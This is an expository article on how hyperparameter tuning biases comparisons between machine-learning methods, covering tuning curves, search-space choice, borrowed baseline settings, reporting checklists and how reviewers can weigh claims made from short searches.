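Some methods need more tuning than others. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues, 2019) proposes including the tuning effort in the comparison. For example, of two optimisers with one hyperparameter each, the first might reach a lower loss but only in a narrow range of values, while the second is nearly as good over a wide range. Comparing their best scores favours the first, but someone who can run only five trials will probably do better with the second.

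One way to compare optimisers fairly is to define each one as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. Researchers can then train many configurations drawn from that distribution and compute a tuning curve, which helps a user choose the optimiser that suits her budget.

In one comparison on nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the optimizer most likely to do best at every budget tested. Variants of plain gradient descent were about 20% behind it at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. On the classification tasks, tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters gave worse average results than tuning the learning rate alone until the budget reached about 16 trials. The larger search space includes the smaller one, so its best attainable score can't be lower, but a short search was unlikely to find it.

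The proposal's weak point is the hyperparameter distribution, since a narrow one centred on good values makes any optimiser look easy to tune. Sivaprasad and colleagues want optimiser designers to publish distributions with their algorithms. They estimated their own by running a wide random search on the benchmark tasks, keeping the configurations within 20% of the best result and fitting a distribution to those. They left this step out of the tuning budget because other people can reuse the distributions. But they then compared the optimisers on the same tasks, so the small-budget scores are probably better than a user would get on a new task. They measured the budget in trials, and their conclusions held when they measured it in time instead.

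### Search spaces that support opposite conclusions

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that the choice of search space can change the result of a comparison between optimisers. They trained VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers. Gradient descent beat Adam when they copied an earlier, widely cited set-up, which tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. Once they also tuned epsilon, a small constant that stops Adam from dividing by zero, all the optimisers did equally well. Each experiment looked sound alone, and its error bars didn't reflect this sensitivity, because repeating runs within one search space doesn't measure the effect of changing the space.

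Adam divides each update by a measure of recent gradient size plus epsilon. When epsilon is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves almost like gradient descent with momentum. In the second search space, Adam could therefore approximate the competing optimizer, which it could not do in the first.

Cooper and colleagues study the problem formally by imagining a demon who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can choose search spaces and seeds, run as many searches as fit into a time t, and throw away the results it dislikes. A method of drawing conclusions is safe if the demon can't use it to support both a claim and its opposite within that time.

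Their defence is a stricter random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if all R groups agree on it. They prove that this is safe if

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

where γ limits how much two allowed search distributions can differ, so that no configuration is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. Suppose each group has ten trials and the demon has time for 10,000. If no configuration can be more than 10% likelier under one distribution than under another, 51 groups are enough, or 510 trials. If a configuration can be twice as likely, the researcher needs 1,012 groups, or more trials than the demon has.

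The assumption also excludes the example that motivated the work. No finite γ relates a search that fixes epsilon at its default to one that varies it, because the second tries configurations that the first never can. The theorem protects a researcher from an unlucky or selective search within roughly agreed ranges, but someone still has to choose the ranges. It also guarantees only that the groups' conclusions are consistent, so they can all agree on the wrong answer if every allowed distribution misses the region where Adam performs well.

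They recommend widening the search ranges until performance starts to get worse. They did this for epsilon, then ran 200 random trials per optimiser with a looser version of the defence, which repeatedly drew small samples of trials and took a majority vote. In 79% of the 10,000 votes, gradient descent did not beat Adam. That is enough for a conclusion if the researcher requires 75% agreement but not if she requires 80%. The proved guarantee doesn't apply to the looser version, but the result shows how weak the evidence for either optimiser was.

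### Tuning that nobody counts

Both proposals measure the search that a researcher runs, but not the tuning done before that search. Adam's default values came from its developers' experiments, and a newly invented optimiser has no such history. When Sivaprasad and colleagues tuned only Adam's learning rate, they also relied on the earlier work behind its other defaults.

Hidden tuning can also favour the new method. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is unusual in reporting its total compute, which was about seven GPU-years. One produced the reported results, and about six went on prototypes, ablation studies and early results. Those six years did not necessarily favour one method, but a reader who added up only the official 140-minute searches would badly underestimate the compute the project used.

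The experimenter's skill is another hidden input. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune the same image classifier. Everyone had the same 15 hyperparameters, type of GPU, random seed and 120-minute limit. The researchers didn't name the dataset or describe the network's design, so that nobody could use remembered settings. Participants watched the loss during training and could stop a run early. The researchers then trained each person's final configuration ten times with different seeds and measured its accuracy on separate test images.

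The participants tried 463 configurations, about 15 each. The rank correlation between months of deep-learning experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with experience. Experienced participants also needed fewer tries to reach a given accuracy. Most of them started with the optional hyperparameters at their defaults, while novices tended to change these right away and more often reported guessing. Everyone who started from the defaults ended above 50% accuracy, while 320 random configurations averaged 42%. Even among experts, final accuracy differed by as much as 5%.

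The study used one small classifier, one task and few participants, and the experienced people may have differed from the novices in other ways. Still, the result suggests that 15 trials by an expert are worth more than 15 by a beginner. The researcher who proposes a method is usually an expert at tuning it and may be a beginner with the baseline, so equal trials by hand can still favour her own method. Anand and colleagues recommend tuning the baseline with equal effort. An automatic search makes equal effort easier to check, although a person still sets the search ranges.

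### What borrowed settings cost

It takes less compute to tune the baseline well once and let later researchers reuse its hyperparameters. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public platform for comparing language-model architectures this way. The platform provides two tuned baselines, based on the Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 designs, at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOPs, or single arithmetic steps). A contributor with a new architecture chooses one of three settings.

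| Setting | What the researcher tunes for the new architecture | Runs | Compute, in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: it copies the baseline's size, data, learning rate and batch size | 5 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| 2 | Model size and amount of data | 20 to 30 | 6 to 9 × 10^20 |
| 3 | Those two, plus learning rate and batch size | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10^22 |

The last row assumes four learning rates and four batch sizes for every combination of model size and budget. Setting 3 therefore takes 64 to 96 times as much compute as Setting 1. The first two settings favour the baseline, because the new architecture trains with a learning rate that suited something else. If it still wins, the result is convincing, but if it does worse, the cause could be the architecture or the borrowed settings.

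A formula fitted to all the baseline runs gives an estimate of what a borrowed learning rate costs. If the learning rate is r times the best one for the chosen batch size, then

extra loss = h × (r + 1/r − 2)

The number h measures how sensitive the model is. For the Qwen3.5 baseline,

h = 17.9 × M^(−0.075) × D^(−0.242)

where M is the number of FLOPs per training token and D is the number of tokens. Take M = 10^10, which is a model of roughly 1.5 billion parameters, and D = 10^10. Then h = 17.9 × 0.178 × 0.0038 ≈ 0.0121. At twice or half the best learning rate, the bracket is 0.5, so the extra loss is about 0.006.

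The table converts the extra loss into compute. Two larger Qwen3.5 runs suggest that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about 0.076 at this scale.

| Learning rate wrong by a factor of | Extra loss | Extra compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.016 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.039 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.098 | 140% |

The effects of a mis-set learning rate are similar in size to the gains that papers report. A baseline whose learning rate is wrong by a factor of five could account for the 1.4× speedup that some optimiser papers claimed, and an error of a factor of 2.5 could hide or create the 1.1× speedup that the careful re-test found at 1.2 billion parameters. An error of a factor of two matters less, but its effect is still twice the 0.003 that the optimiser study treated as a real improvement.

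A batch size twice or half the best one adds a little more loss, about 0.007, if the learning rate suits that batch size. The formula is also symmetric, so it doesn't include the sudden divergence that can occur when the learning rate is too high.

At this scale, the fitted best learning rates for the Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 baselines are within about 6% of each other, so using either rate for both would barely hurt performance. Setting 3 is safer for changes that shift the best learning rate a lot, as some LoRA variants do.

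Wang and colleagues also found a limit to their formula. They trained a one-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 150 billion tokens, about 13 times as many tokens per parameter as in the longest baseline runs of that size. The best learning rate at the chosen batch size was about 3.6 times the predicted one. The run near the predicted rate had a loss of 2.512, compared with 2.488 for the best run. All the runs were within 1% of the lowest loss, but the difference of 0.024 is larger than many claimed gains. A researcher who searched for the best learning rate for a new architecture but used the predicted rate for the baseline could have reported an improvement of that size even if the new architecture was no better.

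The researchers searched again for Qwen3.5's hyperparameters at this scale, which took about eleven times as much compute as one training run with the resulting settings. They then used those settings for OLMo3. After this stage, OLMo3 scored 26.2 on a set of general tasks and Qwen3.5 scored 27.9, but the researchers don't use these scores to rank the two models because they tuned the settings only for Qwen3.5.

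### The same reduced sweep for both sides

When a full search at the target size would take too much compute, researchers can give every method the same small search. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether language models benefit from training on synthetic data, such as sequences of nested brackets or patterns generated by simple rules, before they train on ordinary text.

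In their longest experiment, the researchers trained models with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. They compared a baseline trained only on text with two methods that used synthetic data for 1% of the tokens. For each of the three, they tried the same four learning rates with one seed, then repeated the best rate with more seeds. They chose the other hyperparameters using smaller runs. Neither synthetic method did better than the baseline.

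This design supports the comparison much better than it supports the individual scores. The four learning rates spanned only a factor of two, from 0.0037 to 0.0075, around a value extrapolated from the baseline's shorter runs. The Qwen3.5 case shows that such an extrapolation can be off by more than a factor of two. If it was wrong here, all three models trained with a poor learning rate, and their losses are loose upper bounds on the best attainable ones. The difference between methods would still be about right if the error raised each loss by about the same amount. But the method based on simple rules did best at 0.0075, the highest rate tried, while the baseline and the nested-bracket method did best at 0.006, so a wider sweep might have helped the rule-based method more.

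At smaller budgets, Stern and colleagues ran full searches with up to 30 trials for each method. The baseline had four hyperparameters to tune, while the synthetic methods usually had eight, because their first phase has its own learning rate, schedule and batch size. With the same number of trials, the synthetic methods therefore probably ended up further from their best possible scores. Some experiments also had a bias in the other direction, because the researchers searched with two optimisers for the synthetic phase and kept the better result.

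The gaps between methods were small enough for the choice of tuning program to matter. At the smallest budget with plentiful text, one synthetic method was 0.0009 bits per byte behind the baseline. When two tuning programs were run on the same method and budget, one found a configuration 0.0028 bits per byte better than the other did. So the finding that synthetic data did not clearly help is well supported, but the exact order of methods this close together is not.

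### When the two methods are not equally sensitive

Using the same hyperparameter value for two methods can still put one at a disadvantage. Earlier work on synthetic data had fixed the scale of the initial random weights at the same value for the baseline and the synthetic-data method. Stern and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found that synthetic data lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the scale of the initial token embeddings. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0% and made the two methods indistinguishable, so the original scale had hurt the baseline more. They didn't retune the amount of synthetic data for the new scale, so the synthetic-data method might do better there than this experiment shows.

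Using the same procedure for every method can also put the control at a disadvantage. Earlier studies included a control in which ordinary text replaced the synthetic data, and they restarted its optimiser and learning-rate schedule between phases, as they did for the synthetic methods. Those methods need a new schedule because their data change abruptly, but the control doesn't, and Stern and colleagues found that restarting made its final loss worse.

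The ArchSpace formula shows how the density of a sweep affects this unfairness. Suppose method A has sensitivity h = 0.012 and method B is four times as sensitive. If both are tested at the same learning rates, spaced by factors of ten, a method's best rate can differ from the nearest one tried by a factor of up to 3.2. This raises A's loss by up to 0.018 and B's by up to 0.071. With rates spaced by factors of two, the largest increases are 0.0015 and 0.006. Covering the range from 0.0001 to 0.1 takes four runs per method at the wider spacing and 11 at the narrower one. The seven extra runs per method cut the possible bias against B from 0.053 to about 0.004.

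An equal sweep is fair for comparing best attainable scores if it is fine enough that the remaining tuning error is much smaller than the claimed gain. A coarser sweep is still fair for a user who would run the same sweep, because a method that is hard to tune is worse for her.

A researcher can estimate each method's sensitivity to a hyperparameter with a few runs. *How to scale your HEP ML models* describes training at several learning rates and fitting a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the rate. The bottom of the parabola is the best rate, and its steepness measures the sensitivity. There, adding extra training objectives to a model that classifies particle jets roughly doubled the best learning rate at the reference size and batch, so copying the simpler model's rate would have put the new model at a disadvantage.

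## What papers disclose, and how to weigh it

Readers need a description of the tuning to tell a fair comparison from an unfair one, because both can produce the same table of scores. Most papers leave out at least part of that description.

### What a full disclosure contains

Dodge, Card and colleagues, who introduced tuning curves in *Show Your Work*, also published a checklist for reporting a hyperparameter search. It includes the range of each hyperparameter, how values were chosen, the number of trials, the criterion for selecting the best configuration, that configuration, and a tuning curve or similar measure. It also includes the hardware, the average running time, and a validation score beside every test score. Researchers have all of this once the search is over, so reporting it requires no extra model training.

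The problems described in earlier sections call for a few more facts, above all the same details for every baseline.

| Fact | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Range of each hyperparameter, and which ones stayed fixed | Whether the best values lie at the edge of a range, and which settings the search could never try |
| Search method | Whether a tuning curve makes sense, and whether someone else could repeat the search |
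| Number of trials, including crashed and abandoned ones | Roughly how far the search stopped below the best attainable score |
| Hardware and time per trial | Whether equal trials also meant equal compute |
| Data used to pick the winner, and data used to score it | Whether selection bias has raised the score |
| Number of seeds, and whether the score is a mean or a maximum | How much of the score could be luck |
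| All of the above for each baseline | Whether unequal tuning could explain the gain |

Researchers can easily leave out failed trials. Suppose a random search of ten trials produced the five scores used earlier (70, 74, 75, 78 and 80) and five runs that diverged and scored 10. If the researcher reports only the runs that finished, the 2019 formula gives an expected score of 77.3 for the best of two trials. Including all ten trials gives 59.5, which is the figure needed by someone who has time for only two trials.

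The search method affects how well a model family appears to perform. Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti (2023), in *Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts*, ran several search strategies with equal budgets on a benchmark that already contained the result of every configuration. Random search estimated the performance of one group of networks fairly accurately, while a popular Bayesian method greatly overestimated it.

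*Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short, useful note on its baselines. The researchers trained AI agents to find promising recipes for solar cells and compared them with six standard search algorithms. They tuned three of the six, with eight trials each and two seeds per trial, and listed the values they chose. Random search had nothing to tune, and the other two kept their default settings.

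These details show two weaknesses. Tuning runs lasted 500 evaluations, but runs in the main comparison lasted 3,000, so the chosen settings may suit much shorter runs. Eight trials are also a more thorough search for the algorithm with one tuned setting than for the one with three. Neither weakness proves that the baselines are badly tuned, but readers can check both.

### What researchers report in practice

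Dodge, Card and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language technology, and none included every item on their list. Most (74%) gave at least some of the winning hyperparameter values, but only 14% named the search strategy, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched. Readers could often copy the final settings but could rarely judge how good they were likely to be.

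Researchers who apply machine learning in other fields often report even less. Of 64 such papers published in three leading political science journals between 2016 and 2021, 13 gave the final hyperparameter values and explained how the researchers found them. Another 15 gave only the values, two described only the tuning, and 34 gave neither. These counts cover the papers and their appendices but not the released code, which might contain the values. In medicine, *Using artificial intelligence to predict patient outcomes from patient-reported outcome measures* reviewed 94 papers. Of the 47 that reported tuning, only 16 gave the hyperparameters they used.

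*Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues, 2026) surveys 168 conference papers from 2016 to 2025 on search algorithms, many of them inspired by natural selection. Only 25 of the papers tuned any of their settings automatically. Many omitted the parameter ranges, and random seeds were among the least reported items. Only three supplied enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the original team. On average, papers reported 62% of the applicable items, with no significant change over the ten years.

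Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, randomly sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. Nineteen linked to their analysis code, and almost half gave too little information for a straightforward reproduction. Of the 67 papers with links to data or code, 24 had at least one broken link.

These surveys cover specialised fields, and reporting at the main machine-learning conferences may be better. But recent benchmark papers also vary in how they tune baselines. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) examined one baseline from each of 20 scientific benchmark papers. Seven papers had run a hyperparameter search, three had tuned on validation data, and ten had used only fixed settings. When a new method beats one of those ten baselines, part of the gain may come from the baseline's lack of tuning.

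Failed reproductions seem to be more common when papers omit details. Fostiropoulos and colleagues examined 142 replication studies in ReScience C, a journal that publishes them. Of these, 115 (81%) reproduced the original results, 13 partly reproduced them and 14 failed. The original studies that couldn't be reproduced lacked hyperparameter details about 20% more often than the others, and code about 16% more often. With so few failures, these differences depend on a handful of papers. Researchers also choose which studies to replicate, so the 81% success rate probably doesn't apply to the whole field.

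A successful replication shows only that the published settings give the published score, which can be true even when a baseline is under-tuned. *Trustworthy Model Evaluation on a Budget* (2023), by the same three researchers, cites earlier work which found that most experiments at top conferences used fewer than 50 trials and hand-picked hyperparameters.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist, and *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) includes a copy. Authors must state whether the paper specifies "all the training and test details" needed to understand the results, including the hyperparameters and "how they were chosen". They may put the full details in an appendix or release them with the code. They must also state whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical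 significance.

A researcher who picked every setting by hand in an afternoon can truthfully answer "Yes" as long as she says so. The question doesn't mention the number of trials or the baselines. The answer can be as short as the one in *Greedy Alignment Principle for Optimizer Hyperparameter Selection* (2025), which is "Yes" and a pointer to one section and one appendix. Readers have to follow the pointer to find out how thorough the search was.

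The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs EMNLP, asks authors whether they discussed the experimental set-up, including "hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values". It also asks them to state whether a result is a mean, a maximum or a single run.

Two other conferences ask for more. AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, asks authors whether the paper states "the number and range of values tried per (hyper-) parameter" and the criterion for choosing the final setting. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) contains a completed copy of this checklist. The AutoML conference, which specialises in automated tuning, asks authors whether they used the same evaluation protocol for every method, including the same resources. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) contains an example.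 Only the AutoML question directly concerns equal treatment of the baseline, and none of these questions requires authors to count failed trials.

Authors don't always take the checklist questions seriously. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the published checklists of 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. Authors who answer "Yes" must cite the relevant section, and those who answer "No" must explain why. Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of the explanations for "No" to be poor, usually because they were very short or empty. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answer to one of its sub-questions.

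Authors may also worry that an honest "No" will count against them. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "Yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but authors who know about the pattern still have a reason to answer "Yes" whenever they plausibly can. The analysis also found that some authors gave the same answer to every question.

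NeurIPS tries to reduce this worry by instructing reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Reviewers still don't have to accept every claim in the paper. If a team admits it didn't tune the baseline, a reviewer can welcome the admission and still reject the conclusion that the new method is better.

### Two candid disclosures

Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2022) answered "No" to the ACL's question about hyperparameter search for *SUPERB-SG*, a benchmark that compares 14 pre-trained speech models and one simple baseline on five tasks, such as speech translation and noise removal. They explained that they had not searched in a unified way, but had taken some settings from official code or related work and searched for others themselves. They released all the final settings and state elsewhere that each result comes from a single run with the same seed.

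The answer is honest, but it gives no ranges or numbers of trials, so a reader can't tell how much tuning each task or model received. This matters most for close results. In a test of speech recognition on unfamiliar languages and casual conversation, the best model, HuBERT Large, had an average error rate of 44.08%, compared with 44.69% for wav2vec 2.0 Large. Both models needed extra measures, such as a learning-rate warm-up, to train stably on some of the data. A gap of 0.6 points between two single runs with different adjustments is weak evidence that either model is better. The simple baseline's error rate was 63.58%, and a modest search is unlikely to close a gap that large.

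Tsai and colleagues also retrained five of the models on three tasks, using task networks about half and twice the usual size. The order of the models barely changed. This supports the broad ranking, although task network size is only one of the hyperparameters that could affect it.

Their reported running times help explain why they didn't do a full search. Training one of the models on all five tasks took 185 GPU-hours, on several types of GPU. If the other models took as long, running every model once on all five tasks would take about 2,800 GPU-hours, and 20 trials of each would take about 55,500, or more than six years on a single GPU. The researchers kept the pre-trained models frozen partly so that groups with limited computing resources could take part.

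Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, describes a much smaller search in more detail. Bayizere tried three configurations of a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by medical urgency. The configurations differed only in learning rate and the number of frozen layers, and took 115, 70 and 95 minutes on two processor cores. Bayizere writes that "three points do not characterise a response surface", meaning that they don't show how the score depends on the settings, and calls the outcome inconclusive on the boundary between critical and urgent cases.

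This search was tiny, but readers can weigh it more easily than the one behind *SUPERB-SG* because they know exactly what was tried and what it cost. Bayizere similarly argues that readers who don't know the cost can't tell an exhaustive sweep from three runs. The disclosure also shows that a longer search would have helped little. The evaluation set has 17,942 rows, but they are variations on nine sentences, so more trials would mainly have found the configuration that best suited those nine.

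Bayizere makes one claim that the search doesn't support, which is that a few hundred training steps are the right budget for this problem and not a compromise forced by the hardware. The claim may be true, but the three runs varied settings other than the number of steps.

### Weighing four kinds of claim

How much a short search matters depends on what the researchers conclude from it.

| Claim | What a short search does to it | Disclosed fact that settles the doubt |
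|---|---|---|
| "Reaches at least this score" | Leaves it true but possibly loose | Whether the score came from fresh data, and from how many seeds |
| "Beats the baseline" | Can create the gain, if the baseline's search was shorter | The baseline's trials, ranges and starting point |
| "Does not help" | Can hide a real gain | Whether the researchers retuned after adding the component |
| "Follows this trend" | Can bend the trend, because small models usually lose more | The number of trials at each model size |

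A hypothetical paper on image classification reports a score of 80.8 for its new method and 80.0 for the baseline, a gain of 0.8 points. The researchers ran 20 random trials for the new method and three for the baseline, and trained every configuration with one seed. They chose each method's best configuration on validation data and scored it on 5,000 fresh test images.

**"Our method reaches at least 80.8."** Random variation can undermine this claim, but the length of the search does not. Suppose runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Testing on a sample of 5,000 images adds a standard error of about 0.57 points, for a combined error of about 0.7. Subtracting a one-sided 95% margin supports a claim of "at least 79.7". The margin would have to be larger if the researchers had picked the best configuration on the test images.

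**"Our method beats the baseline."** The unequal searches could account for the whole gain. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and the scale in the earlier gap formula is five points. With 20 random trials for the new method and three for the baseline, the new method would typically lead by 0.2 points if one hyperparameter matters, 0.9 if two matter and 1.3 if four matter. Using only one seed adds further doubt, because even if both methods had the same expected score after tuning, the new one would lead by 0.8 points or more in about 8% of single-run comparisons.

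The baseline's starting point could change this estimate a lot. If its three trials were small adjustments to settings its developers had already tuned on the same dataset, they were probably much closer to the best than three random draws would be. If the settings came from a different dataset, they might be worse. The paper should report where the three configurations came from.

The researchers can check the claim without more training. From the new method's 20 validation scores, they can calculate its expected best score in three trials and compare that with the baseline's best of three. If two hyperparameters matter, the new method's score would drop by about 0.9 points, which would eliminate its lead. This calculation is valid only if the 20 trials were independent random draws.

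A stronger check would be to give the baseline 17 more trials and then train each method's best configuration five more times with new seeds. That takes 27 runs, slightly more than the 23 in the original searches. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.25 points, so a gain that stayed at 0.8 points would be convincing.

Unequal tuning budgets are harmless when the model with the smaller budget wins, because, as Dodge, Card and colleagues point out, tuning the winner more won't change the result. Their example is the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for about 1,500 trials. Comparing a less-tuned new model with that LSTM supports a conclusion only if the new model wins, because a loss could be due to either the model or its smaller budget.

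**"The extra objective does not help."** Suppose the researchers also added a second training objective to the new method, kept the winning settings, and saw the score fall from 80.8 to 80.6. A drop of 0.2 points is well within the noise between single runs. The settings were also tuned without the objective, and the objective may need a different learning rate, as the particle-jet classifier in the previous section did. A separate search with the objective in place would address this. If 20 trials and several seeds still showed no gain, the researchers could say they found none within that budget, which is more informative than one failed attempt.

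A paper might report that its method's advantage grows with model size, with gains of 0.2 points for a small model, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. If all three of the baseline's tuning trials used the small model and the researchers copied the settings to the larger ones, the baseline's learning rate may have become steadily less suitable as model size increased, which alone could make the gain grow.

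If they instead ran a three-trial search at every size, the likely error is in the opposite direction. Small models tend to need more trials, so the baseline would be furthest from its best at the smallest size, and the measured gain would tend to shrink as the models grew. A growing gain would then be fairly good evidence of a real trend. The reported gains are the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know at which sizes the trials were run.

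### Should reviewers demand more tuning?

Reviewers of a paper like this can ask for more trials, but researchers disagree about how often they should. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) argues for asking. It examines studies that judge a training dataset by fine-tuning a model on it and testing the result. The researchers found that many of these studies picked hyperparameters arbitrarily and that the choices were often worse than the best available, which made the conclusions unreliable. They recommend trying a small pool of settings on each dataset and comparing the datasets at their best settings from that pool, and they call the extra compute "a necessary sacrifice".

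The re-tests described earlier, such as Lee and colleagues' tuning of the LoRA variants, support the concern that limited tuning makes comparisons unreliable. Unreliable comparisons also lead other researchers to waste time and compute building on methods that offer no advantage. A few more baseline runs for the original paper can take much less of both.

The argument against asking for more hyperparameter tuning is that some groups lack the computing resources. *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards* compared a classical statistical model of patient survival with several machine-learning models, repeating every simulated scenario 1,000 times. The researchers had no access to high-performance computing, so they kept the default settings for the machine-learning models and acknowledged that tuning might have improved them. As a partial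 check, they ran 100-trial random searches on samples of real data about stroke patients.

The researchers could not have done that study if a reviewer had insisted on tuning in every repetition. The disclosure still lets a reader weigh the results. Default settings handicap the machine-learning models, so a scenario in which one of them wins is stronger evidence than one in which it loses. Strict tuning requirements would also favour large laboratories, which would then decide most questions about which methods work. Even 20 trials can be out of reach for a benchmark designed to include groups with less compute, as *SUPERB-SG* shows.

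Both arguments are sound, but they conflict less than they seem to. The false gains come largely from unequal tuning, and researchers can equalise tuning without using more compute. If the invented paper had split its 23 trials into 12 for the new method and 11 for the baseline, the new method's typical advantage from unequal tuning would have fallen from about 0.9 points to under 0.05, assuming that two hyperparameters matter. Its score would typically have dropped by only about 0.1 points. A reviewer can reasonably expect a roughly even split from any group, however small, if the two methods take about as long to train.

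Ready-made settings can help a group that can run each method only a handful of times, or only once, when equal tuning is no help. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) offers lists of five configurations for the optimiser NadamW. The researchers compare these lists with other ways to use five trials, such as a sweep over five learning rates or a five-step Bayesian search, and don't expect them to match hundreds of trials. A reviewer who asks for five baseline runs from a public list is making a modest request. However, the lists come from earlier tuning on other tasks, so they may suit a standard baseline better than an unusual new method.

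If the researchers can't do more runs, they can narrow their claims to fit the tuning they did. The invented paper's claims would change as follows.

| Original claim | Narrower claim |
|---|---|
| Our method beats the baseline by 0.8 points. | Our method reached 80.8 with 20 trials and the baseline reached 80.0 with three. More tuning might close the gap. |
| The extra objective does not help. | The extra objective did not help at settings chosen without it. |
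| Our method's advantage grows with model size. | The gain grew across three sizes when the baseline kept the settings tuned at the smallest. |

Narrowing a claim's wording takes no compute, and a reviewer can ask for it without excluding anyone. It works only if the narrower wording also appears in the abstract, which is all many people read. Gringras and Salahshoor found that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested, which suggests that authors often drop such qualifications there.

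If the 0.8-point gain is the paper's only contribution, narrowing the claim leaves little worth publishing, and a reviewer has good reason to ask for the 17 missing baseline trials.
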